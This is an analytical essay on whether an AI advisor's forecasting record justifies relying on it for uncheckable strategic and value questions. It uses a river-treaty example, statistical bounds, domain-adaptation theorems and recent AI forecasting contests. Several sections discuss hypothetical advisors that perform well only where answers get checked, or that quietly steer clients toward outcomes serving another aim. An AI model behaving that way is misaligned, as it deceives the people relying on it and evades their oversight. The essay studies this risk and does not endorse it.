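# Does an AI advisor's record on checkable questions justify trusting it on uncheckable ones?

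## What is inferred when a good record is taken as a reason for trust?

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends and explains while people decide and act. Narrow ones already exist. *AI as IA* (2025), a study of AI as a way to extend human thinking, gives the example of "robo-advisors" that help people plan their finances. It also discusses possible future advisors on moral and prudential matters. A moral advisor would start from the client's stated values and work out what follows from them.

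Other writers want AI advisors in government. The researcher Carl Shulman said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that trustworthy AI advisors could have cut the damage from COVID-19 at nearly every stage, from the first hospital cases in Wuhan to the delayed American tests and the vaccine rollout. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes building and testing AI tools for decision-making advice early, so that many people already use them by the time AI greatly speeds up its own development.

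A client deciding whether to listen to an advisor would naturally look at its track record, meaning its scored results on questions whose answers later became known. A question is checkable if the client can establish the answer in time and with reasonable effort or expense. Whether a piece of code runs and whether a bill will pass this month are both checkable. A question is uncheckable if the client cannot establish the answer before having to act, or ever. Much of what Shulman hopes for is uncheckable, such as working out what a rival government intends. A client who acts on advice without being able to judge its content is deferring to the advisor, and needs a reason to do so.

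### The inference in steps

The usual reason goes like this:

1. The advisor has been right, again and again, on checkable questions.
2. So the advisor is reliable.
3. So its advice on uncheckable questions deserves reliance too.

Anyone with access to the scores can confirm step 1. Step 2 is ambiguous, because "reliable" could mean reliable on questions like the scored ones or reliable on questions in general. A long enough record supports only the first reading, while step 3 follows only from the second. The inference therefore needs a further premise about how the scored questions resemble the unscored ones.

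Philosophers make a similar argument, which Lange (2025) calls the "track-record" argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. If an authority reliably outperforms you, the argument goes, you will be right more often by adopting its verdict than by mixing in your own judgement. Lange thinks this goes too far, and that people should treat an AI system's output as one reason among their own. But Lange still recommends deferring by default to a system with a well-established advantage, unless one of four warning signs is present. One is "domain mismatch", where the question lies outside the system's validated domain.

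An uncheckable question looks like a domain mismatch almost by definition, since nobody has validated any answers to it, but whether it is one depends on how broadly the domain is defined. If an advisor has a fine record on foreign elections, its validated domain might be "international politics" or only "yes-or-no questions that resolve within a year". Lange's rule gives very different advice in the two cases.

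### A minister, a river and three questions

Suppose a water minister must decide on a treaty that will divide a river's water between the minister's country and its upstream neighbour for twenty years. The minister has an AI advisor that has made 1,000 forecasts on subjects such as elections, rainfall and grain prices. They scored well, in that events the advisor gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. The minister asks the advisor three questions.

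- (a) Will the neighbouring government fall by June?
- (b) Which of three negotiating strategies leaves the country safest in 2045: demanding a fixed volume of water each year, accepting a percentage of whatever flows, or signing a short interim deal and building reservoirs before bargaining further?
- (c) How much hardship should people accept now, in rationing and lost harvests, for the sake of later generations?

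Question (a) resembles the thousand before it, and the minister will know the answer by July. Question (b) calls for strategic advice, meaning advice on which long-run course to take. Such advice depends on what would happen under the courses not taken. Question (c) calls for value-laden advice, which depends on facts and on what is worth wanting. The advisor may answer all three equally fluently, in which case the minister can't tell from the answers where the record stops applying.

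### The verifiability reply

Much of the optimism about AI advisors rests on the argument that AI which only advises people is safe because people can check its advice. This argument, which can be called the verifiability reply, would make an advisor's record almost unnecessary.

An early form came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation. The passage, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, contrasts "tool" AI with "agent" AI. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. LessWrong's *Tool AI* explains that the software plots a route and shows it to the user but doesn't drive the car. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it.

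Judging is often easier than producing, which further supports the reply. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of smartphones, which are much easier to judge than to build. Wei gives other examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and any layperson can see whether a website works, though a team of engineers may have needed years to write it.

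Wei also describes work that can take longer to check than to produce, such as an essay in which every statement has to be verified. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it does people good would take years. Strategic advice looks much more like the diet than like a sudoku, whose solution is quick to check.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the harshest version of this objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the organisation Karnofsky was criticising.) He argues that when a system is smarter than people in some domain, they can't work out the consequences of its plans by inspecting them, because the plans take effect through a huge and only partly understood world. If people could foresee all of a plan's effects, the system that wrote it would have to be weaker than they are in that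 domain. On this view, people are least able to check the most valuable advice.

That seems right about consequences, but a client can check other things too. The minister can ask for sources, test the arithmetic and have a hydrologist look at the flow estimates. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) suggests building on such checks and says that, as AI becomes more capable than people, assistance may need to supply evidence, tests or checkable subtasks so that people can assess answers they could not have produced. This reply is more modest than Karnofsky's, and better. How much it helps depends on how much of a question can be split into parts that people can check.

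It also depends on how well people check, and the evidence on that is not encouraging. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then had them discuss five of these with an AI assistant. In the opening conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistants with a helpful history persuaded them 67% of the time and those with an unhelpful history 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently unhelpful assistant still persuaded people 48% of the time, against 38% for the helpful one. The questions were tricky by design (people in a trial run got about half right), so this was a demanding test of unaided judgement, though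 question (b) is surely more demanding still.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise finds that people don't separate correct from incorrect AI advice well enough, and that they follow AI advice too little overall. Having a person and an AI system judge each case independently, with a tiebreaker where they disagreed, worked better than giving the person AI advice. This held even when the advice came with explanations, but not where people were no more accurate than chance. Nobody knows whether the minister's staff would do better than chance at predicting the state of the region in 2045, so this exception may apply to them.

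So the track record comes in as a substitute. The minister can't check this answer, but somebody did check the last thousand.

### Why a question resists checking

More time or money can remove some obstacles to checking, but not others. A forum post on AI evaluation, *benchmarking real work*, usefully divides what it calls "fuzzy" tasks into those whose goal is unclear and those whose goal is clear but where it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached it. The treaty case needs a finer division.

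Sometimes the answer comes too late to inform the decision. In 2045 people will know how secure the country's water is, but the minister has to sign long before then. An archive of old advice could let later ministers check how earlier advice of this kind turned out.

Sometimes checking an answer takes too much time or money. An independent model of the whole river basin might take years and more money than the ministry has. Checking can also be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* discusses AI-written safety research that looks good to human judges, where the direct way to find out whether it is good would be to build a superintelligent system. The minister has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since one sure way to learn whether the neighbour would respond to a new reservoir with force is to build it.

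Other answers concern a course not taken. If the minister demands a fixed volume, by 2045 we will know something about how that went but have no direct evidence about the other two strategies. Waiting does not help us check such answers, which is how strategic advice differs from a long-range forecast.

Experts also cannot agree on some questions that have a factual answer. For example, historians may still dispute why an earlier treaty on the same river collapsed. Shulman expects AI to help with such questions, and notes that some people do better than others on these subjects, which suggests that skill is involved. But the people qualified to grade the advisor's answer would grade it differently.

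Last, there may be no agreed standard of correctness. Two ministers could accept every fact about the river and the economy and still disagree on (c) because one gives more weight to people now living. Philosophers are divided on whether such questions have right answers. Even if they do, the ministers have no standard they would both accept for checking an answer, and further study of the river won't give them one.

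### Taking question (b) apart

Question (b) mixes several of these. An answer to it has at least five parts, and only some of them can ever be scored.

| Part of the advice | In the treaty case | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | The river's flow next summer; the neighbour's population in 2045 | Yes for the near ones; too late for the far ones |
| Causal claims | "Demanding a fixed volume will push the neighbour to build a dam" | Only in part: one strategy gets a trial, and past treaties give indirect evidence |
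| Choice of options | Why these three strategies, and no jointly owned dam? | Hardly: an option that nobody raised leaves no wrong answer behind |
| Framing | Whether "safest" means enough water, no war, or freedom from outside pressure | No, though people can argue about it |
| Weighting | How much certain loss to farmers a small chance of severe shortage is worth | No |

The 1,000 forecasts are direct evidence about the near end of the first row. They are also some evidence about the causal claims, because an advisor that understood nothing about why governments act would struggle to predict what they do. The record should therefore count for something on (b), but the connection weakens further down the table. In each of the 1,000 cases, someone gave the advisor a finished question with fixed terms and a date on which the answer would be known. In (b), the advisor has to do much of the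 work of formulating the question itself. It could get every forecast right and still give bad advice, by leaving out the jointly owned dam or by treating safety as a matter of cubic metres.

### Competence and motivation

So far the worry has been that the advisor might not be good enough at the rest of the table. A client also has to ask what the advice is for. Competence is the ability to reach good answers in a domain. Motivation is whatever the system's behaviour in effect aims at, such as helping the client or appearing to. (The word implies nothing about whether the system has feelings.)

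People who study trust already distinguish an advisor's competence from its honesty and goodwill. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses a standard questionnaire with separate items for the advisor's perceived expertise, integrity and benevolence. The definition of an authority that Lange adopts makes a similar distinction, requiring the authority to be both able and willing to help.

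A thousand good forecasts are very hard to produce by luck, so they are strong evidence of competence at forecasting, but much weaker evidence about motivation. An advisor that aims to help the minister would forecast well, but so would one that aims at high scores, the minister's long-run approval, or a treaty outcome the minister would hate, because accuracy serves all of these aims as long as someone is keeping score. The record does rule out cruder cases, such as an advisor that shades its scored forecasts to please the minister and loses points for it, but it can't rule out a bias that doesn't lower the advisor's score.

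In Shulman's example of what such a bias might look like, someone deciding how to regulate OpenAI asks ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes, and gets a proposal very favourable to OpenAI. ChatGPT's scores on physics questions would not help that person decide whether to believe the proposal.

Yudkowsky offers a general reason to expect this gap. When a system has a wrong belief, reality "hits back" because the prediction fails, and training can then correct the fault. Training has no similar way to correct an aim that fits the test cases but diverges from the intended one elsewhere. His main evidence is human evolution, which is a single case and a loose analogy to machine training, so his conclusion that capabilities will generalise further than alignment is far from established. The narrower point that training on a score corrects only faults that affect the score doesn't depend on that analogy.

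### Relying on a tool, trusting an agent

Whether an advisor's motivation matters depends on what sort of thing the advisor is. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) draws on an older philosophical distinction between reliance and trust. To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing, as a climber relies on a rope. Trust is reliance plus an extra factor, which on the account the paper follows is the belief that the other party has a commitment and will meet it. That is why people feel betrayed when somebody breaks their trust, but only let down when an alarm clock fails. It is also possible to rely on a person without trusting them. In an example from the philosopher Annette Baier, Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits, but would have had no cause to feel betrayed if he had slept in.

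A climber trusting a tested rope has to ask whether the load and the weather match the conditions of the test. An agent raises a further question because, unlike a rope, it might behave well during the test for the sake of what comes after. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a swindler who is helpful and cooperative until she has won her victim's confidence.

Developers have not settled whether they are making a tool or something more like a person. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues place Anthropic at one end, because its published constitution for its model Claude discusses Claude much as one would a person. At the other end they put the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a system designed to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data. Its training never rewards an answer for its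 effects, which should leave the system with no preference about outcomes. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "honest". Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that honesty belongs with trust, and that a safety case for a pure tool should be made in terms of reliability.

If the design works as intended, the minister could mostly stop worrying about the advisor's motivation, but not about its competence. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power from their safety guarantee, and there is little data on twenty-year treaties over this river.

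## What must be true for a record to carry over?

The minister has plenty of data on questions like (a), whether the neighbouring government will fall by June. If new questions come from the same source as the thousand old ones, the advisor's record is an ordinary statistical sample, and standard methods show how much the minister can learn from it.

### When new questions are like the old ones

In the best case, the ministry's staff review all 1,000 forecasts and find no serious blunder, such as an invented fact or a misread question. Let p be the chance that the advisor blunders on any one question of this kind. The chance that it avoids a blunder is then 1 − p on one question and, if blunders are independent, (1 − p)^n on n questions.

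With a blunder rate of 1%, a clean run of 1,000 would be a freak event, with odds of about 1 in 23,000. With a rate of 0.1% it would happen more than a third of the time. To find the highest rate that still fits the record tolerably well, set the chance of a clean run at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

So the minister can be 95% confident that the advisor blunders on fewer than about 0.3% of such questions, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so this upper limit is always close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

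Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. In the published series Eypasch examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. But the series were small, so the rule's upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations.

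The bound also depends on the forecasts being independent. If the 1,000 forecasts covered only 50 elections, with twenty questions on each, an advisor that understood an election would tend to get all twenty right. At worst, the record would count as only 50 observations, and the bound would rise to about 6%.

The choice between three negotiating strategies in (b) is a strategic question, and the rate p covers only questions from the old source. Strategic questions have their own blunder rate, q. The advisor has no scored answers to them, so n is 0. Since (1 − q)^0 equals 1 for any q, every rate from 0 to 100% fits the record equally well. Another million clean forecasts would lower the bound on p to about 3 in a million but would not narrow the range for q. Five strategic questions with known answers, all handled without a blunder, would lower the bound on q to 45%.

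### How little testing can prove about rare disasters

Even for familiar questions, a clean record is weak evidence about very rare failures, which may be the ones the minister fears most. The classic treatment is a software engineering paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, in which Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what anyone can conclude when a program has never failed.

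Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing, and that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate should assign a probability of T/(T + t) to the program running another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, the observer should assign a probability of one half to another 1,000.

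Engineers sometimes need far more than this. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the original paper grew out of requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure from testing alone, testers would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

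The other option is to start with a strong belief that the program is good. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand, and so would more or less have to believe the program had those odds before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. No practical amount of testing would find most of those faults.

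A minister who wanted 95% confidence that the advisor gives ruinous advice less than once in 100,000 questions would need about 300,000 answers without a ruinous one. The minister can't infer from a thousand good answers that ruinous advice is that rare. But this standard may be too strict. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons fail fairly often, so a robot surgeon could reduce risk while being only moderately dependable, and the same could hold for advice on treaties.

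They also warn that a program's reliability is relative to its environment, which bears directly on (b). The same operating system may do well at one site and badly at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

### Where a good record stops helping

The minister usually knows something about the advisor besides its score. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all of that knowledge openly, and warns that a cautious 95% bound can backfire when someone uses it as an estimate in a later decision. The 0.3% above is the highest blunder rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate could easily be much lower.

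Bayes's theorem is the standard way to combine earlier knowledge with new evidence. Suppose that before seeing the record the minister has three hypotheses about the advisor, with a probability for each. (The numbers are invented.)

- It is generally reliable, and gets 95% of questions right whether or not anyone can check them. Probability 0.70.
- It is selectively reliable, and gets 95% of checkable questions right but only guesses at uncheckable ones. Probability 0.20.
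- It is mediocre, and gets 60% of questions right everywhere. Probability 0.10.

To update, multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the record would be if that hypothesis were true, then divide by the sum of the three products. A generally reliable advisor and a selectively reliable one perform identically on checkable questions, so the record is equally likely under both. Call that likelihood L, and let M be the likelihood of the record if the advisor is mediocre. The new probability that the advisor is generally reliable is then:

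0.70 × L / (0.70 × L + 0.20 × L + 0.10 × M)

As the record grows, M becomes tiny compared with L and the last term drops out. L then cancels, leaving 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78.

| Record so far | Generally reliable | Selectively reliable | Mediocre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 right out of 5 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 19 right out of 20 | 0.78 | 0.22 | Under 0.001 |
| 950 right out of 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.22 | Practically 0 |

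Nearly all of the change in the probabilities comes from five answers, and the last 980 add almost nothing. The good record has also made selective reliability slightly more probable, because that hypothesis gains a proportional share of the probability that the mediocre one loses. The odds of general to selective reliability are still 7 to 2, as they were before the advisor answered anything. A minister who had started with 0.45 on each would finish with 0.50 on each.

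Still, 0.78 is high. If one of the three strategies in (b) is best and a selectively reliable advisor picks among them at random, the minister should expect the advisor to choose correctly about 81% of the time. The ministry's own staff might well do worse. But that figure assumes the advisor's failures on uncheckable questions are innocent guesses. An advisor that deliberately steered its client toward a particular choice could do worse than chance. A later section covers that possibility.

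Only evidence that is more likely under one of the surviving hypotheses than the other can change the 7-to-2 odds, so no number of further forecasts like the old ones would change them. An old strategic question with three options could, if somebody knows the answer and the advisor has never seen it. A generally reliable advisor would get it right 95% of the time, and a guesser a third of the time. One right answer would therefore raise the probability that the advisor is generally reliable from 0.78 to 0.91.

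The example assumes that L is the same for both hypotheses, but a real record contains more than a single score. A steady fall in accuracy as forecasts reach further ahead would be more likely if the advisor's skill runs out than if it is general. So the minister should look at how accuracy varies within the record as well as at the total score.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Machine-learning researchers meet the same problem when they train a system on one kind of data and use it on another, such as a spam filter that moves to a new user's inbox. They call the task domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly it can go. Their theorem covers systems that answer yes or no, so it fits strategic advice only by analogy. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples of questions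 grow, it reads:

e_new ≤ e_old + ½d + λ

Here e_old is the system's error rate on the old questions and e_new is its error rate on the new ones. The other two terms depend on the set of rules the system could have learned in training. A rule is any way of assigning yes or no to every question.

The divergence, d, measures how different the two groups of questions are. Two rules in the set may disagree more often on one group than on the other. The value of d is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rates across all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires a sample of both kinds of question but none of the answers.

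The last term, λ (lambda), measures how well any single rule could do on both groups. Each rule has an error rate on the old questions and another on the new ones, and λ is the smallest sum of the two for any rule.

The proof is short. Let r be the rule with that smallest total.

1. On a new question, the system can be wrong only if r is wrong or the system disagrees with r.
2. By the definition of d, the system and r disagree on the new questions at most ½d more often than on the old ones.
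3. On an old question they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as e_old plus r's error rate on the old questions.
4. Adding these up gives e_old, ½d and both of r's error rates, and r's two error rates together are λ.

If the advisor errs on 5% of the old questions, ½d is 0.10, and λ is 0.04, then it errs on at most 19% of the new ones. If λ is 0.40 instead, the limit is 55%, which is useless for yes-or-no questions because random guessing would be wrong on about 50%.

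Ben-David and colleagues note that nobody can estimate λ without answers to the new questions, and that anyone with enough of those answers wouldn't need the old domain. In their own experiment, they trained a program to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones, using reviews of products such as books and kitchenware, and tested it on reviews of clothing. They assumed that λ was negligible, which was reasonable because words of praise mean much the same across these products. Training on less similar products led to more errors, as the theory suggests. But the estimated distance from clothing was already well above one half for books and for DVDs, so the bound guaranteed nothing useful even in this simple case.

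Similarity between the checkable and uncheckable questions doesn't guarantee that a record carries over, either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a system may fail to adapt even when the divergence between its old and new inputs is zero. For example, two people may receive the same sorts of email, but if one wants newsletters and the other regards them as spam, no single filter suits both. Question (c), on how much hardship people should accept for later generations, might be like this if the right answer depends on whose values count.

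The bound has another weakness for a large AI model, which could learn an enormous range of rules. Adding rules to the set can only lower λ, by including a better compromise, but it can also only raise d, by including a more extreme pair. If the old questions are easy to tell from the new ones, a big enough set will contain one rule that is right on everything and another that is right on every old question and wrong on every new one. These two rules never disagree on the old questions and always disagree on the new ones, so ½d equals 1 and the theorem allows an error rate of 100%.

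That pair is an extreme version of the generally reliable advisor and the selectively reliable one. A useless bound means that the mathematics supplies no guarantee, so any confidence about (b) has to come from somewhere else, but it is not evidence that the advisor will fail.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that without answers from the new domain, no method, however clever, can guarantee success there unless the new questions resemble the old ones and some single rule does well on both. Both conditions are necessary even if the same question always has the same right answer in both domains.

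They also studied giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. The minister might do this by counting the advisor's longest-range forecasts most heavily. They found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but reweighting the old cases helps greatly with one task and does great harm with the other.

These results concern training a system to do well, whereas the minister only wants to know how well an existing system will do. Predicting that is generally no easier. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the system or about how the new questions differ, finding the system's accuracy on them is as hard as finding the best possible way to answer them. The minister needs the advisor because that is hard to do for (b).

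People can still make useful estimates if they make an assumption, and Garg and colleagues offer a method based on the advisor's confidence. If the advisor got 90% of the old questions right, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of its old answers exceeded. If only 60% of its new answers exceed that level, the method predicts that 60% of them are right. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

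The method works when a system becomes less confident on questions it is less likely to get right. If an advisor sounded equally sure about elections and about the year 2045, the method would predict 90% accuracy on both, even if the advisor were less accurate about 2045. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any other, must fail for some kinds of shift between the original data and the new data.

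### "Reliable" and "reliable when checkable"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar puzzle about emeralds long before these theorems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets it out. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald first examined after t.

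"Reliable when checkable" has the same structure. It fits every case in the record as well as "reliable" does, but the two differ on the uncheckable questions that matter to the minister.

The date in the definition of "grue" isn't a good reason to dismiss it as a trick word, because "green" can be defined with a date too. Goodman showed this by adding a partner, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. To someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen, "green" would be the word with a date in it, meaning grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. So the form of the words can't show which hypothesis to prefer.

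Goodman's own solution was to prefer the word with the better history of use in predictions, a property he called entrenchment. Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, objects that people's habit of using a word is no evidence about emeralds. That seems right, and it applies to advisors too. People are used to calling one another reliable without qualification, but they formed this habit with human beings, so it is little evidence about how a particular AI system works.

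In one way the advisor is a harder case than the emeralds, because anyone can look at an emerald once t has passed. Suppose the minister takes a strategic question from an old treaty, whose outcome historians know, and puts it to the advisor. This is a good test of whether the advisor's skill runs out at forecasts of a year or so. But a right answer wouldn't count against the hypothesis that the advisor is reliable only on questions that somebody will check, because the treaty question is one of those. The jump from 0.78 to 0.91 is therefore possible only when testing for the first kind of limit. The second kind could exist only if something in the system responded to the prospect of a check, and whether that could happen is a separate question for later.

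Selective reliability also deserves to be taken more seriously than grue. The limit on training that Yudkowsky pointed out is an obvious possible cause of selective reliability, whereas no known process would make unexamined emeralds blue.

### Is general reliability the simpler hypothesis?

Many people will find this too sceptical. They may reply that everyone prefers "green" to "grue" because it is simpler, and that "reliable" is simpler than "reliable except where nobody can check". If simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors, the minister could start well above 7 to 2 and stay there.

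Sober thinks simplicity is never a reason on its own. People expect the next emerald to be green because they believe that emeralds share a physical structure that fixes their colour. Without some such belief about the underlying process, past emeralds are no guide to the next one.

An example adapted from Sober's shows how much the process matters. Someone fills an urn with 1,000 balls taken at random from a huge supply that is half red and half green. You draw 250 balls without putting any back, and all of them are green. It is now far more probable than before that all 1,000 were green, because 250 balls that could have been red were not. Yet the next ball is still as likely to be red as green, since each ball entered the urn independently of the others. If someone had instead filled the urn from a sack of balls that were all one colour, the same 250 draws would make the next ball almost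 certain to be green.

So the appeal to simplicity is fair when there is reason to think one ability produces both kinds of answer. Suppose the advisor forecasts elections and grain prices by working out what governments and farmers want and what they are able to do. Comparing treaty strategies needs much the same ability. If the advisor had that ability and still failed on (b), something else would have to explain the failure. The minister could reasonably count the need for this extra explanation against selective reliability.

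But a system can score well without such an ability. Perhaps the advisor has learned that governments usually survive the next few months and that next month's grain price is usually close to this month's. These rules of thumb work very well for the near future but poorly for 2045. An advisor that relies on them needs no extra mechanism to be reliable only on near-term questions, just as a pocket calculator needs none to be reliable at arithmetic and useless on treaties. For such a system, general reliability would need more explaining than selective reliability.

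To tell these cases apart the minister needs to know how the developer made the system. Several findings would support a high prior on general reliability:

- The training included long-run decisions from history, with feedback based on how things turned out.
- Researchers have evidence that the system uses the same internal reasoning on short-run and long-run questions.
- Earlier systems made in the same way did well when the answers to their harder questions eventually came in.

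Other findings would undermine the case for general reliability. The developer may have given feedback on outcomes only for short-run questions and rewarded whatever answers people liked on everything else. It may also have tried many versions and released the one that scored best on questions like the thousand in the record, which selects only for that score. If the minister learned such things and came to consider general and selective reliability equally likely, the same record of 950 right answers out of 1,000 would support a probability of only 0.50 for general reliability.

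Evidence from earlier systems is the most tempting kind because it looks like a track record for the developer. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). So if five earlier advisors had all given strategic advice that turned out well, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of doing the same.

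Even this figure assumes that the new system is similar enough to the old ones to be grouped with them. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to software that carries out a pilot's commands in flight. They say that nobody had a convincing way to measure such similarity. Comparing AI systems is harder still because developers change their methods quickly. For a twenty-year treaty, the minister would want to see how advice given at least twenty years ago turned out, but any system that old would have little in common with the one now advising the ministry.

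## What do forecasting records show about longer and stranger questions?

Forecasting provides an especially clean track record because an advisor has to give a number before anyone knows the answer, and the outcome is known a few weeks or months later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing human experts this way in the 1980s, after noticing how much respected analysts disagreed about the Cold War. The specialists did barely better than random guessing, as Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock later found a small group of people who did much better. These "superforecasters", as he called them, are now the usual human standard for AI forecasters.

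### The Brier score

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Suppose the water minister's advisor gives a 70% chance that the neighbouring government will fall by June. Count the outcome as 1 if it falls and 0 if it survives. The score is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

- If the government falls, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it survives, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

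A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens.

The rule rewards honest probabilities. If the chance is 70%, an advisor that says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it exaggerates to 90%, its expected score worsens to 0.25, the same as if it had said 50%.

But the score also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Suppose a forecaster covers very stable governments, of which one in a hundred falls each year, and answers 1% every time without studying any of them. That earns a score of about 0.01, which looks excellent. The forecaster is even perfectly calibrated, since events given a 1% chance happen 1% of the time. An analyst of close elections who knows that the favourite in each has exactly a 60% chance would have an expected score of 0.24, and nobody could do better on those elections.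 So before being impressed by the advisor's 1,000 forecasts, the minister should find out how many were as easy as the ones about stable governments.

### Level with the best people on short questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus deals with this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions. In its FutureEval series, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of ten leading bots. Wilson (2026) reported the spring 2026 results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The professionals answered 99 of the 297 scored questions and finished ahead by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 ahead. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

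By summer the professionals' lead over the bots had fallen to 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), which could easily be chance. Metaculus calculates points with a logarithmic rule, not the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap is like the professionals giving 61% to what happened while the bots gave it 50%. With a 0.26-point gap, the bots would have given it nearly 61% too. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

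People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a bot was leading the summer Cup on 20 August 2026 and bots held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems finished first and second when the Cup ended in September, the first win for an AI. In early July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. With about fifty questions, luck can affect the rankings a lot. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

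The third main source is ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps generating new questions (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is Tetlock, runs it. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to Harford, by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index, the best AI systems scored 68.8, and ordinary people averaged 62.8.

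The index takes the square root of an adjusted Brier score, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. The best people and the best machines both still score closer to 50 than to 100. Without the adjustment for difficulty, the lazy forecaster above would get 90 and the brilliant election analyst 51.

The comparison depends heavily on that adjustment, because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and the AI systems have been answering different ones since. FRI warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone, though teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but its point about teams is fair. Even so, AI systems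 have now performed about as well as very good human forecasters in three separate contests, and they have improved quickly since mid-2025.

### How near is the near future?

The questions in all three contests are mostly about the near future. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved between January and May 2026. A typical one asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another asked whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. One of the Cup's questions asked who would win the coming Nepali elections. On ForecastBench, half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One of the second kind asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

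A system released in 2026 can have a live record only on questions that have resolved since then, so the newest and most capable advisors will always have the shortest records. The minister's question (b), about which treaty strategy leaves the country safest in 2045, concerns an outcome about nineteen years later than any in those records.

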